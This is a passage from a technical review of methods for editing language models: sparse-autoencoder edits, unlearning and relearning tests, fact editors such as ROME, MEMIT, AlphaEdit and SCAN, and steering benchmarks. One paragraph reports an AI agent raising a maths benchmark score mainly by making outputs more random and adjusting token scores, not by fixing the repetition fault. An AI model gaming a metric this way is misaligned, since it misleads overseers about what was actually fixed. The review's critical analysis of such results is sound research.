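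The SAE edit worked less well in larger models. The remaining response was 0.11 in the model with about 3 million parameters, 0.35 with 60 million and 0.58 with 400 million, even though the edit covered four heads in the largest model and three in the others. In the larger models, the response was spread over more heads. Fine-tuning repaired the flaw at all three sizes. By contrast, PISCES removed more of its targets from an 8-billion-parameter model than from a 2-billion-parameter one. It searches every layer and can rewrite many rows, so the physics edit's decline may be due more to how few places it changed than to the size of the network.

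Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tested Cammarata's argument for using neurons, on a small scale, by looking for single neurons that could replace the SAE feature. Some accounted for up to 12 percent of the response, but none was active on most of the weak particles without also being active on normal ones.

### Editing weights without a dictionary

The AI agent in the physics comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, had no SAE. It could read the model's code and weights and make up to 50 queries to a tool that returned predictions, activations or scores for a proposed edit. It could also ask for the predictions that a repaired model should make. It usually built a small detector for weak particles in an early MLP block and hid those particles from later attention heads. The remaining error differed by up to a factor of three between runs with the same prompt, and the number of changed parameters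 ranged from 142 to about 10,000.

The approach follows Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who call it weight-space programming. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises their results and tries to reproduce them. Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Using at most 50 batches of forward passes on practice problems, Astra traced the repetition to one direction written by the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19. It subtracted this direction from 64 output vectors in each block, changing 0.016 percent of the weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 percent.

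This edit resembles PISCES, since both remove a direction from the vectors that MLP neurons write. Astra found its direction without a dictionary, but later tests make that weaker evidence that the SAE is unnecessary. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, and Claude raised the benchmark score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent with a different edit. It left the middle of the network unchanged, made the edited model's choice of tokens more random, and adjusted that model's scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the benchmark score to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent. A large gain on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that an editor has found the cause of the repetition.

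The size of Astra's gain also depends on the test settings. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) evaluated the published Astra edit without the usual penalty on repeated tokens and with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Under these settings, the edit raised the MATH-500 score only from 15.6 to 24.0 percent, while an edit of about 140,000 weights found by gradient descent raised it to 48.0 percent. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several AI models on 42 tasks of this kind and concluded that frontier agents can read small networks and write working control programs as weights, but "cannot yet patch language models". The agents they name include Claude Opus 5.5 but not Astra.

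All of these agents were repairing a behaviour and could measure their success with a score. Removing knowledge is a different problem, because a model that scores low on questions about a subject may still have the knowledge.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger developed a relearning test for this. The tester fine-tunes the edited model on texts about the forgotten subject, leaving out any that contain an answer to the test questions, and then asks those questions again. Training on texts about Quidditch, for example, shouldn't teach the model that Dumbledore's sister was called Ariana. If the model gives her name afterwards, the edit probably hid the fact and left it in the weights.

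Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test with the filtered Wikipedia article on each concept. In the table below, accuracy is again a percentage of the unedited model's. The share regained is the rise in accuracy during relearning divided by the drop the edit caused, calculated from the averages.

| Method | Gemma, accuracy after relearning | Share regained | Llama, accuracy after relearning | Share regained |
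|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 52.1% | 43% | 100.8% | 101% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.5% | 73% | 102.3% | 109% |
| ELM | 85.4% | 83% | 103.1% | 104% |
| RMU | 79.4% | 74% | 93.2% | 93% |
| PISCES | 51.5% | 43% | 65.4% | 63% |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were about equal before relearning, leaving 7.7 and 8.3 percent of the original accuracy. After relearning, the figures were 65.4 and 93.2 percent, a gap well outside the confidence intervals of 7 to 8 points. Two edits with similar scores on a question-and-answer test can thus differ greatly in how much knowledge they leave in the model. Fine-tuning methods such as RMU and ELM can block access to a subject with changes that a little further training undoes. PISCES reverses the rows that promote the concept, so training has to rebuild those rows or bypass them.

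PISCES is still far from removing knowledge completely, since more than half of what Llama had lost came back after training on texts that did not contain the answers. Some of this could be due to knowledge in attention heads, in rows below the threshold, or in concepts for which the SAE had no good feature.

MEMIT did about as well as PISCES on Gemma, with accuracy after relearning of 52.1 percent against 51.5 percent, but it badly damaged the model. Coherence fell to 49.5 percent of its original level and MMLU to 56.9 percent. A model this damaged may fail to answer because it has trouble producing any answer, so low accuracy after relearning is evidence that the knowledge was removed only if the model otherwise works. Gemma still worked after the PISCES edit, with coherence at 98.8 percent and MMLU at 97.2 percent.

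The test has other weak points. A model may still be able to infer an answer from texts that don't state it exactly. Fine-tuning may also make a model better at answering questions on the subject, which could explain scores slightly above 100 percent, although these are within the margin of error. Without a control model that never learned the concept and was trained on the same texts, we can't tell how much of PISCES's 65.4 percent is old knowledge returning and how much is new learning or better guessing. A determined attacker might also use far more text than one Wikipedia article.

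Relearning affects run-time edits too, since a company may let customers fine-tune a model and then reapply its clamp. Muhamed and colleagues saw slow recovery when they fine-tuned a model under DSG, but this result is hard to interpret because they trained on the forbidden questions themselves, so the model could have learned the answers afresh. Their experiment shows that a model can be taught the subject again despite the clamp, but not whether it still knew the subject, which is what Deeb and Roger's test measures.

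## Changing single facts

An edit that removes knowledge of a subject succeeds if the model stops answering questions about it correctly, but an edit that replaces a fact has to produce one particular new answer. Suppressing features can't do that alone, since clamping a feature for France would not determine which country the model names instead.

Suppose an editor wants a model to place Paris in Japan. The model has to give the new answer however the question is worded. Facts that depend on the country, such as the currency, have to change too, while the city's other attributes, such as its river, have to stay the same. According to *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), researchers usually score success on the direct question, generalisation to paraphrases and related contexts, and locality, which means leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged. Some also score implied facts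 separately and call this portability. The editor still has to decide which facts depend on which, because the edit doesn't specify, for example, whether a Paris in Japan would keep its language.

### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit work

These methods treat the output matrix of an MLP block as a memory. The block's neuron activations at a token form a vector $k$, called the key, and the matrix $W$ turns the key into a value $Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME in 2022, found that recalling a fact depends heavily on a few MLP blocks in the middle layers. ROME takes a key $k_*$ from the last token of the subject's name, and a short optimisation finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix so that $k_*$ leads to $v_*$:

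$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}, \qquad C = K K^{\top}$$

The columns of $K$ are keys from a large sample of ordinary text. The change has rank one. For any other key $k$, it shifts the output by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\; \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much of the edit for a new fact also applies to an old one. Suppose the new key is $(1, 1)$ and an old key is $(1, 0)$. Without $C$, the fraction would be one half. If ordinary keys use the first coordinate much more than the second, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the fraction falls to $0.01/1.01$, or about 1 percent. ROME therefore disfavors directions that many other facts use but does not exclude them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the formula without $C$ and conclude that ROME has no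 explicit way to protect other facts, which overstates ROME's weakness.

MEMIT changes many facts at once. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $V_1$ the values they should lead to, the update to one layer is

$$\Delta = R\, K_1^{\top} \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

where $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$. This is a least-squares compromise between inserting the new facts and preserving the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. With five layers, the first makes a fifth of the required change, the next makes a quarter of what remains, and so on, so no single matrix has to change much.

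AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a restriction. Let $K_0$ hold sampled keys for knowledge that should stay the same. AlphaEdit finds the directions that these keys don't use and builds a projection $P$ that keeps only those directions. Since $P K_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the old outputs unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0 + \Delta\,(P K_0) = W K_0$$

In the earlier example, if the old keys use only the first coordinate, $P$ keeps only the second. The old key $(1, 0)$ then gives exactly the same output as before, and the edit acts on $(1, 1)$ through its second coordinate. If the new key had been $(1, 0)$, no edit would have been possible. The complete update is

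$$\Delta P = R\, K_1^{\top} P\, Q^{-1}, \qquad Q = \lambda I + \left(K_1 K_1^{\top} + K_p K_p^{\top}\right) P$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier, so that new edits interfere less with them, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change.

### After thousands of edits

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only a limited number of directions are free for edits. Suresh and Hariharan tested both limits. They first repeated the original experiment on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.25 percent of the edits and 93.40 percent of the paraphrases. But its score on neighbouring subjects, which the edits were not supposed to affect, fell from 89.48 to 68.96 percent. A neighbouring subject's key can lie partly outside the space that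 the sampled keys span, and the projection doesn't protect that part.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model preferred the new answer.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
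| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

This score only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that no longer distinguishes them scores about 50 percent. At 5,000 edits, all four models were near that level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have filled up, but this doesn't explain GPT-J's recovery. The standard errors imply that the last column covers all 10,000 edits. Even if all of the later 5,000 edits succeeded, GPT-J's score there would require at least 95 percent of the first 5,000 to work, although about half of them had failed earlier. A fault in the test at 5,000 edits seems at least as likely as a real recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

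Other abilities also declined. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J declined less. Even after 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text while scoring well on the probability tests. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the original code for generating text, but fixing it restored coherent writing only in the unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the remaining damage came from the code or from the edits.

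AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45.25 percent of edits succeeded. Gemma normalises each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds it unchanged. The method also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability, which suggests a fault in the test setup. *EvoEdit* (2025), a newer method that also works with unused directions, reports stable results after 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B.

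### Facts that follow from the edited one

Roi Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effects" for the consequences of changing a fact. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. They found that the leading editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, failed to change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

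One possible reason, based on ROME's algebra, is that the update changes the matrix's output for keys similar to the one for Paris. A question about which cities are in Japan produces a different key, so the edited matrix returns almost the same value as before. The edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject but doesn't update related knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

Training may handle implied facts better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes teaching a model new facts by training it on stories about them. On MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, Llama 3.1 reached a portability score of about 86 percent. After five successive batches of new facts, it scored between 85 and 86 percent on the latest batch and about 84 percent on the earlier ones. Locality was 97.1 percent after one batch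 and 95.7 percent after five.

### Whether features separate one attribute from another

A feature-based edit could avoid some of these problems if separate features represented a city's country and its continent. The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of separation in cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes.

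To change which country the model assigns to Paris, the experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the values of a chosen set of features $F$ at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replace those features' values with the ones from Tokyo. This is called an interchange intervention. Unlike a clamp to −500, it uses only values that the model produces in ordinary use.

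For a target attribute $A$, an original entity $E$ and a source entity $E'$, the cause score is the share of cases where the answer changes to the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause} = \Pr\left[\text{answer for } A = A_{E'}\right]$$

The isolation score is the average share of cases where the other attributes keep their original values:

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\left[\text{answer for } B = B_E\right]$$

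where $n$ is the number of attributes. The final score is the mean of the two. In the Paris example, a perfect result would be a model that answers "Japan" for the country while still answering "Europe" for the continent and "French" for the language.

That result would make no geographical sense. RAVEL counts a changed continent as an error, whereas a test of ripple effects would count it as a success. RAVEL therefore measures whether an editor can control attributes independently, not whether the model's knowledge is consistent after an edit. An editor needs independent control to choose which implied facts to change, but it must still make those changes.

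Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding $F$ in Llama-2-7B. Their SAE had 16,384 features. The neuron method learns a mask that selects neurons, which in these studies are individual dimensions of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace from examples of the desired change. Its multi-task version, MDAS, also trains on examples where the other attributes should stay the same. The table gives the results for cities that were not in the training data.

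| Method | Country changed | Other attributes kept | Continent changed | Other attributes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 15.2% | 82.5% |
| Neurons | 70.6% | 44.8% | 70.0% | 65.9% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 86.4% | 67.3% |
| MDAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 69.2% | 92.1% |

SAE features and neurons did about equally well at changing the country, and both usually disturbed the other attributes. For continents, the SAE features preserved the other attributes mainly because the intervention rarely had any effect. An intervention that does nothing would score almost 100 percent on isolation and 0 on cause, or about 50 percent overall. Averaged over all five kinds of entity, SAE features scored 48.6 percent, neurons 52.2 percent and MDAS 60.1 percent.

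The MDAS results show that Llama-2-7B's activations contain a direction or group of directions that changes a city's country with few side effects, but SAE training didn't isolate it. Part of the gap may arise because Huang and colleagues chose SAE features that predicted an attribute but chose neurons by their effect on the answer. Features that detect a concept often have little effect on whether the model expresses it, so this choice put the SAE at a disadvantage. Every supervised method also had trouble separating some attributes, such as a city's country and its language.

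### The GPT-2 comparison

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed that disadvantage by learning a mask over SAE features in the same way as over neurons. They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. Pairing the cities gave 1,600 tests for each attribute, and they kept 20 percent of these for the final evaluation. These are the results for changing the country at layer 5.

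| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Mean | Correct answers after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| DAS | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI's SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| Apollo Research's two SAEs | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83–84% |

Only OpenAI's SAE came close to the neurons at layer 5, and at layer 1 it was slightly ahead, at 73 percent to 71. No SAE came close to DAS. The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, without changing any feature. For OpenAI's SAE, this reduced correct answers to 88 percent, the same as its success rate at changing the country. Keeping the reconstruction error in the activation vector, as a careful clamp does, might therefore have closed much of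 this SAE's gap with the neurons. It would not have closed the gap with DAS, because the country edit still changed the continent about half the time.

None of these edits was narrow. To change the country, the masks replaced 88 percent of the neurons and about two thirds of the active features in OpenAI's SAE. Some of the continents probably stayed correct by luck, because copying everything from another city leaves the continent correct whenever the two cities share one. Chaudhary and Geiger tested only one small model and only cities whose names are a single token.

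### Newer dictionaries

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL among the eight tests in *SAEBench*, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs. For RAVEL, they learn a mask that selects features, then transfer those features' values from one city to another. In their main comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE scored best on RAVEL. This design trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together, so the smallest has to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. This encourages the SAE to keep broad concepts as separate features.

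The advantage may come from a problem called feature absorption. If one concept implies another, as France implies Europe, an SAE can use fewer active features by storing both in the France feature and leaving the Europe feature off for French cities. Replacing the France feature would then change the continent too. Absorption can't be the whole explanation, however, because the training method in *C$^{2}$R* (2026) reduces it compared with an ordinary SAE of the same type, yet gets about the same RAVEL score.

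An SAE that scores better than other SAEs may still score no better than neurons. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tests. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports an isolation score of 0.65 for another newer design, which leaves considerable interference with other attributes.

*MIB* (2025) provides the most direct comparison on larger models, applying the same mask learning to neurons and to ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. One task is to find where a model represents the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, neurons scored 63 percent and SAE features 54 percent on Gemma, compared with 69 and 55 percent on Llama. On two-digit addition, the two were about equal in Gemma, but neurons did better on average in Llama. These tasks don't involve changing facts about the world, but the results give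 little reason to expect that newer SAEs would be better than neurons for changing them.

### SCAN: editing what a feature writes

SCAN goes further than these tests and uses features to insert new answers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, presented the method in March 2026. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but have a different task. An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

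$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - W_{\text{dec}}\, z\right\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h)$$

Each feature $u$ therefore has an encoder that determines when it is active and a decoder vector $d_u$ that represents what the MLP adds when the feature is active. Changing $d_u$ changes what the feature contributes but not when it is active.

One of the test facts is that the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is Dutch. To change it, SCAN runs the model on the prompt and records every active transcoder feature at every layer and token. It then estimates how much feature $u$ influences a later feature or output $v$ by multiplying a gradient by the feature's activation:

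$$a_{vu} = \frac{\partial M_v}{\partial z_u}\, z_u$$

where $M_v$ is the activation of $v$. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, then $A^2$ contains the influences that pass through one intermediate step, and the total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

SCAN keeps only the strongest links. These form a circuit, a map of the features that led the model to answer "Dutch".

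Some features in this circuit are too general to edit. One in layer 19 promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and is also active for a prompt about the native language of Arend Lijphart, another native Dutch speaker. SCAN therefore edits only features that are active on the last token of the subject's name. It adjusts their decoder vectors by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, then stores the new vectors $\hat{d}_u$ and a list of the edited features, $S$.

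The model's own weights stay the same. For each new prompt, SCAN traces another circuit, selects its features $T$ and divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

If the overlap exceeds 0.25, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old decoder outputs to the model's activations:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{u} z_u\,(\hat{d}_u - d_u)$$

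Two lists of 200 features reach the threshold when they share 80, because they then contain 320 distinct features in total.

### Results over long sequences

Liu and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each model. The table shows their CounterFact results as percentages for direct success, success on paraphrases, and locality. MELO stores each edit in a small LoRA module, and GRACE stores replacement values for particular activations.

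| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 5.0 / 2.8 / 4.4 | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.4 / 18.4 / 32.6 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
| MELO | 69.9 / 42.0 / 45.6 | 88.0 / 32.5 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 59.7 / 48.1 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0.4 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100 / 89.3 / 92.0 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |

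SCAN is the only method here that does well on all three measures. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it scored between 91 and 98 percent on paraphrases for these models, and its locality was nearly perfect.

AlphaEdit's paraphrase score of 39.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B is hard to compare directly with the 93.4 percent that Suresh and Hariharan measured on Llama-3-8B after twice as many edits, because the models, settings and scoring all differ. Suresh and Hariharan count a success when the new answer is more probable than the old one, while Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top answer. AlphaEdit's weak result on Gemma is consistent with the problem with that model's normalisation.

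After 3,000 edits with SCAN, the model maintained its performance on six general tests, including MMLU and the maths problems of GSM8K. With MEMIT and RECT, another weight editor, its scores fell towards zero after 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues measured the success of the edits themselves only up to 1,000 edits.

### An edit or a lookup table

SCAN stores a list of changes, compares each prompt with the list and applies any change that matches. GRACE does the same, but it matches by distance between activations, and its matches are so narrow that it misses nearly every paraphrase. SCAN's main advance over GRACE is a better way to recognise that two prompts concern the same fact.

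This also explains why general performance holds up after so many edits. If a maths problem doesn't match any stored fact, SCAN adds nothing, and the model runs as if unedited. MEMIT and AlphaEdit have to fit every new fact into the same matrices, so their changes accumulate. The difference is useful for someone who hosts a model, but it is mainly evidence for using a separate store with a reliable trigger, and weaker evidence about how precise a change to a feature is.

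The trigger seems to respond mostly to the subject. When Liu and colleagues compared all the features in the circuits for Qwen3-8B, the edited prompt's features overlapped less with those of its paraphrases (0.258) than with those of prompts about neighbouring subjects (0.297). When they kept only features active on the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.594 with paraphrases and 0.162 with neighbours. This restriction, rather than circuit tracing alone, made the trigger work.

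CounterFact's paraphrases name the same subject as the edit, and its locality questions name different subjects. A program that searched the prompt for the subject's name, such as "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes", would therefore sort them almost perfectly. This program would be a useful control. If it sorted the prompts as well as feature overlap does, the transcoder would matter only for the change that SCAN injects.

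The difficult case is another question about the same person, such as what Stieltjes did for a living. A language model reads from left to right, so if the question starts with his name, the same features will be active there whatever words follow. Circuit tracing could still select different features for different questions, but SCAN's tests don't show how well it does so. Liu and colleagues describe "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" as a rephrasing of the prompt about his mother tongue, though it concerns a different attribute. A RAVEL-style isolation test would show whether SCAN changes one fact about a person or several.

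Liu and colleagues also didn't test implied facts. A question that describes Stieltjes without naming him might not activate enough of the stored features to trigger the edit, even if the model could identify him. Neither SCAN nor the direct weight editors have been shown to solve the ripple problem.

SCAN does differ from a simple table in one respect, because it injects a change to the decoder vectors of particular features, scaled by how active those features are. A researcher can therefore inspect which parts of the computation changed, which makes the edit more readable than a LoRA module. However, SCAN needs extra computation because it has to trace a circuit, with gradients, for every prompt it checks.

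### Choosing between memory and the prompt

In Cohen's tests, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. But a model may still answer from what it learned in training. SpARE, which Yu Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, uses SAE features to control whether the answer comes from the prompt or from training, but it doesn't store a new fact in the model.

Zhao and colleagues collect questions where the text in the prompt contradicts the model's memory, and record the activations when the model follows each source. They look for SAE features whose activity predicts which source the model will use. At run time, their method, SpARE, subtracts the features associated with one source and adds those associated with the other, without training the model.

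On question-answering tests, SpARE controlled whether the model used the supplied text or its memory about 10 percent better than other methods of editing activations, and about 15 percent better than contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied text. The same features can apply to many facts because they represent a preference for a source rather than knowledge about Paris or Stieltjes. But the new fact has to be in the prompt every time, and a model that follows its prompt more readily will also follow incorrect prompts more readily.

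## Steering behaviour compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is a demanding test of whether a feature does what its label describes. If an editor wants a model to work baseball into its answers, each response has to mention baseball, address the user's request and be in readable English. A model broken by an edit can't do this, although it can appear to pass a test of removal. Steering also allows a direct comparison with the usual ways of changing behaviour, which are an instruction in the prompt and fine-tuning.

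### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The methods that need labelled data learned from these 144 examples, which cost less than a cent per concept.

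To test a steering method on a concept, Wu and colleagues gave the model 10 everyday instructions and tried 14 strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

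$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

or 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, although their ordinary average would be 1.33. A model that answers every question well but never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does one that only repeats the concept's name.

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. They also tested full fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations. For difference-in-means, they computed a dense steering vector from the labelled examples. For SAE features, they added a multiple of the feature's direction at every token.

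They also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction $w$ for each concept. It uses that direction to detect the concept and to produce it. At token $t$ the detection score is $a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_t)$, and during training every activation vector becomes

$$h'_t = h_t + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in \text{top } k} a_s\right) w$$

where the sum covers the $k$ highest detection scores in the text. Training adjusts $w$ so that the model, with this addition, finds the responses that express the concept more probable. A penalty keeps the other detection scores low.

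| Method | Gemma-2-2B, mean of two layers | Gemma-2-9B, mean of two layers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The maximum score is 2, and a response with no zero ratings scores at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5 percent of the responses steered with SAE features had no zero ratings. With prompting on the larger model, more than half must have had none. The larger model also followed its prompts much better than the smaller one, while SAE steering hardly improved.

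### Why the SAE features scored so low

The main limitation of SAE steering is which direction the editor uses, not that it uses only one, since ReFT-r1 also steers along a single direction and scored more than three times as high. SAE training finds directions that help to reconstruct activations, whereas ReFT-r1 finds one that makes the model write about the concept. But difference-in-means isn't trained to affect the output either, and it still beat SAE features on about 59 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. Difference-in-means used labelled examples of the concept, while the SAE method used only an automatic label.

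Those labels are often poor. Wu and colleagues note that they tend to describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas. They tested how much this mattered by using the 144 examples to search the whole dictionary for the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. As a measure of detection they used AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to one without. The feature with the matching label reached 0.695, and the feature chosen from examples reached 0.917. So for most concepts the dictionary did contain a good detector, and the label pointed to a worse one. (Even the better figure is barely higher than that of a simple classifier that counts words, which reached 0.914.)

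Choosing features from examples did not improve steering. These features scored 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of the labelled ones. This fits the distinction between features that detect a concept and features that cause the model to express it, since choosing features that detect a concept better does not improve steering if other features cause the model to express it.

Wu and colleagues' test may have slightly favoured the trained methods, because GPT-4o mini wrote the responses used to train them and then graded the results. That can't explain the whole ranking, since prompting ranked first without training Gemma on those responses. Some other methods that used labelled data did worse than SAE features, including steering with the direction of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), which scored 0.098.

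### Features chosen with supervision

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, which replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had written. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". For each post and feature, they computed the share of the post's tokens at which the feature is active. If this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the feature counts as predicting the tag.

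They then looked for pairs of feature and tag that agree closely. Let TP be the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts a tag that is absent, and FN the number where it misses one. Their score is

$$F = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts that carry the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant that makes rare and common tags comparable. They set $\pi_0 = 0.001$. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, a false prediction then counts about ten times as much as a miss, so the score favours features that are active throughout posts on one subject and rarely anywhere else.

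Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features whose direction had little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs. They clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B at 20 strengths, with 20 instructions at each, and chose the strength separately for each pair.

With features from several of the forums, the overall score came close to the 0.6 or so that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA on this model, but remained below the score for prompting. On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting, which is good evidence that the features cause what their tags describe. A feature tagged "alcohol", for example, made the model translate "good evening" into French correctly and then warn against excessive drinking. Steering did less well on the overall score, which combines the ratings, because it often distorts the rest of the answer. With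 the "China" feature clamped, the model recommended the Forbidden City when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. GPT-4o mini gave that response full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction.

The match with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia's awkward labels, and did not train LoRA on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because a word like "baseball" is easier for a model to interpret, and LoRA might well have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also discards any concept for which it finds no good feature, so they averaged only over the pairs that their filters kept, whereas Wu and colleagues had to score every concept they had sampled.

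Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether easier labels explained all of their results by steering their selected features towards the original Neuronpedia labels. These features still did better than randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels, so selection itself contributed. Filtering features by their effect on the output added only a little, although it had helped Arad and colleagues a great deal. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice of strength may still have been more reliable because they used more instructions per feature.

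The reply shows that Gemma Scope dictionaries contain directions that steer well, and that a person with labelled data can find some of them. But when Jørgensen and Hansen randomly sampled 100 features found without labelled data, they largely reproduced the poor result in *AxBench*. Some automatic labels are evidently good enough, but an editor needs the supervised step to identify them.

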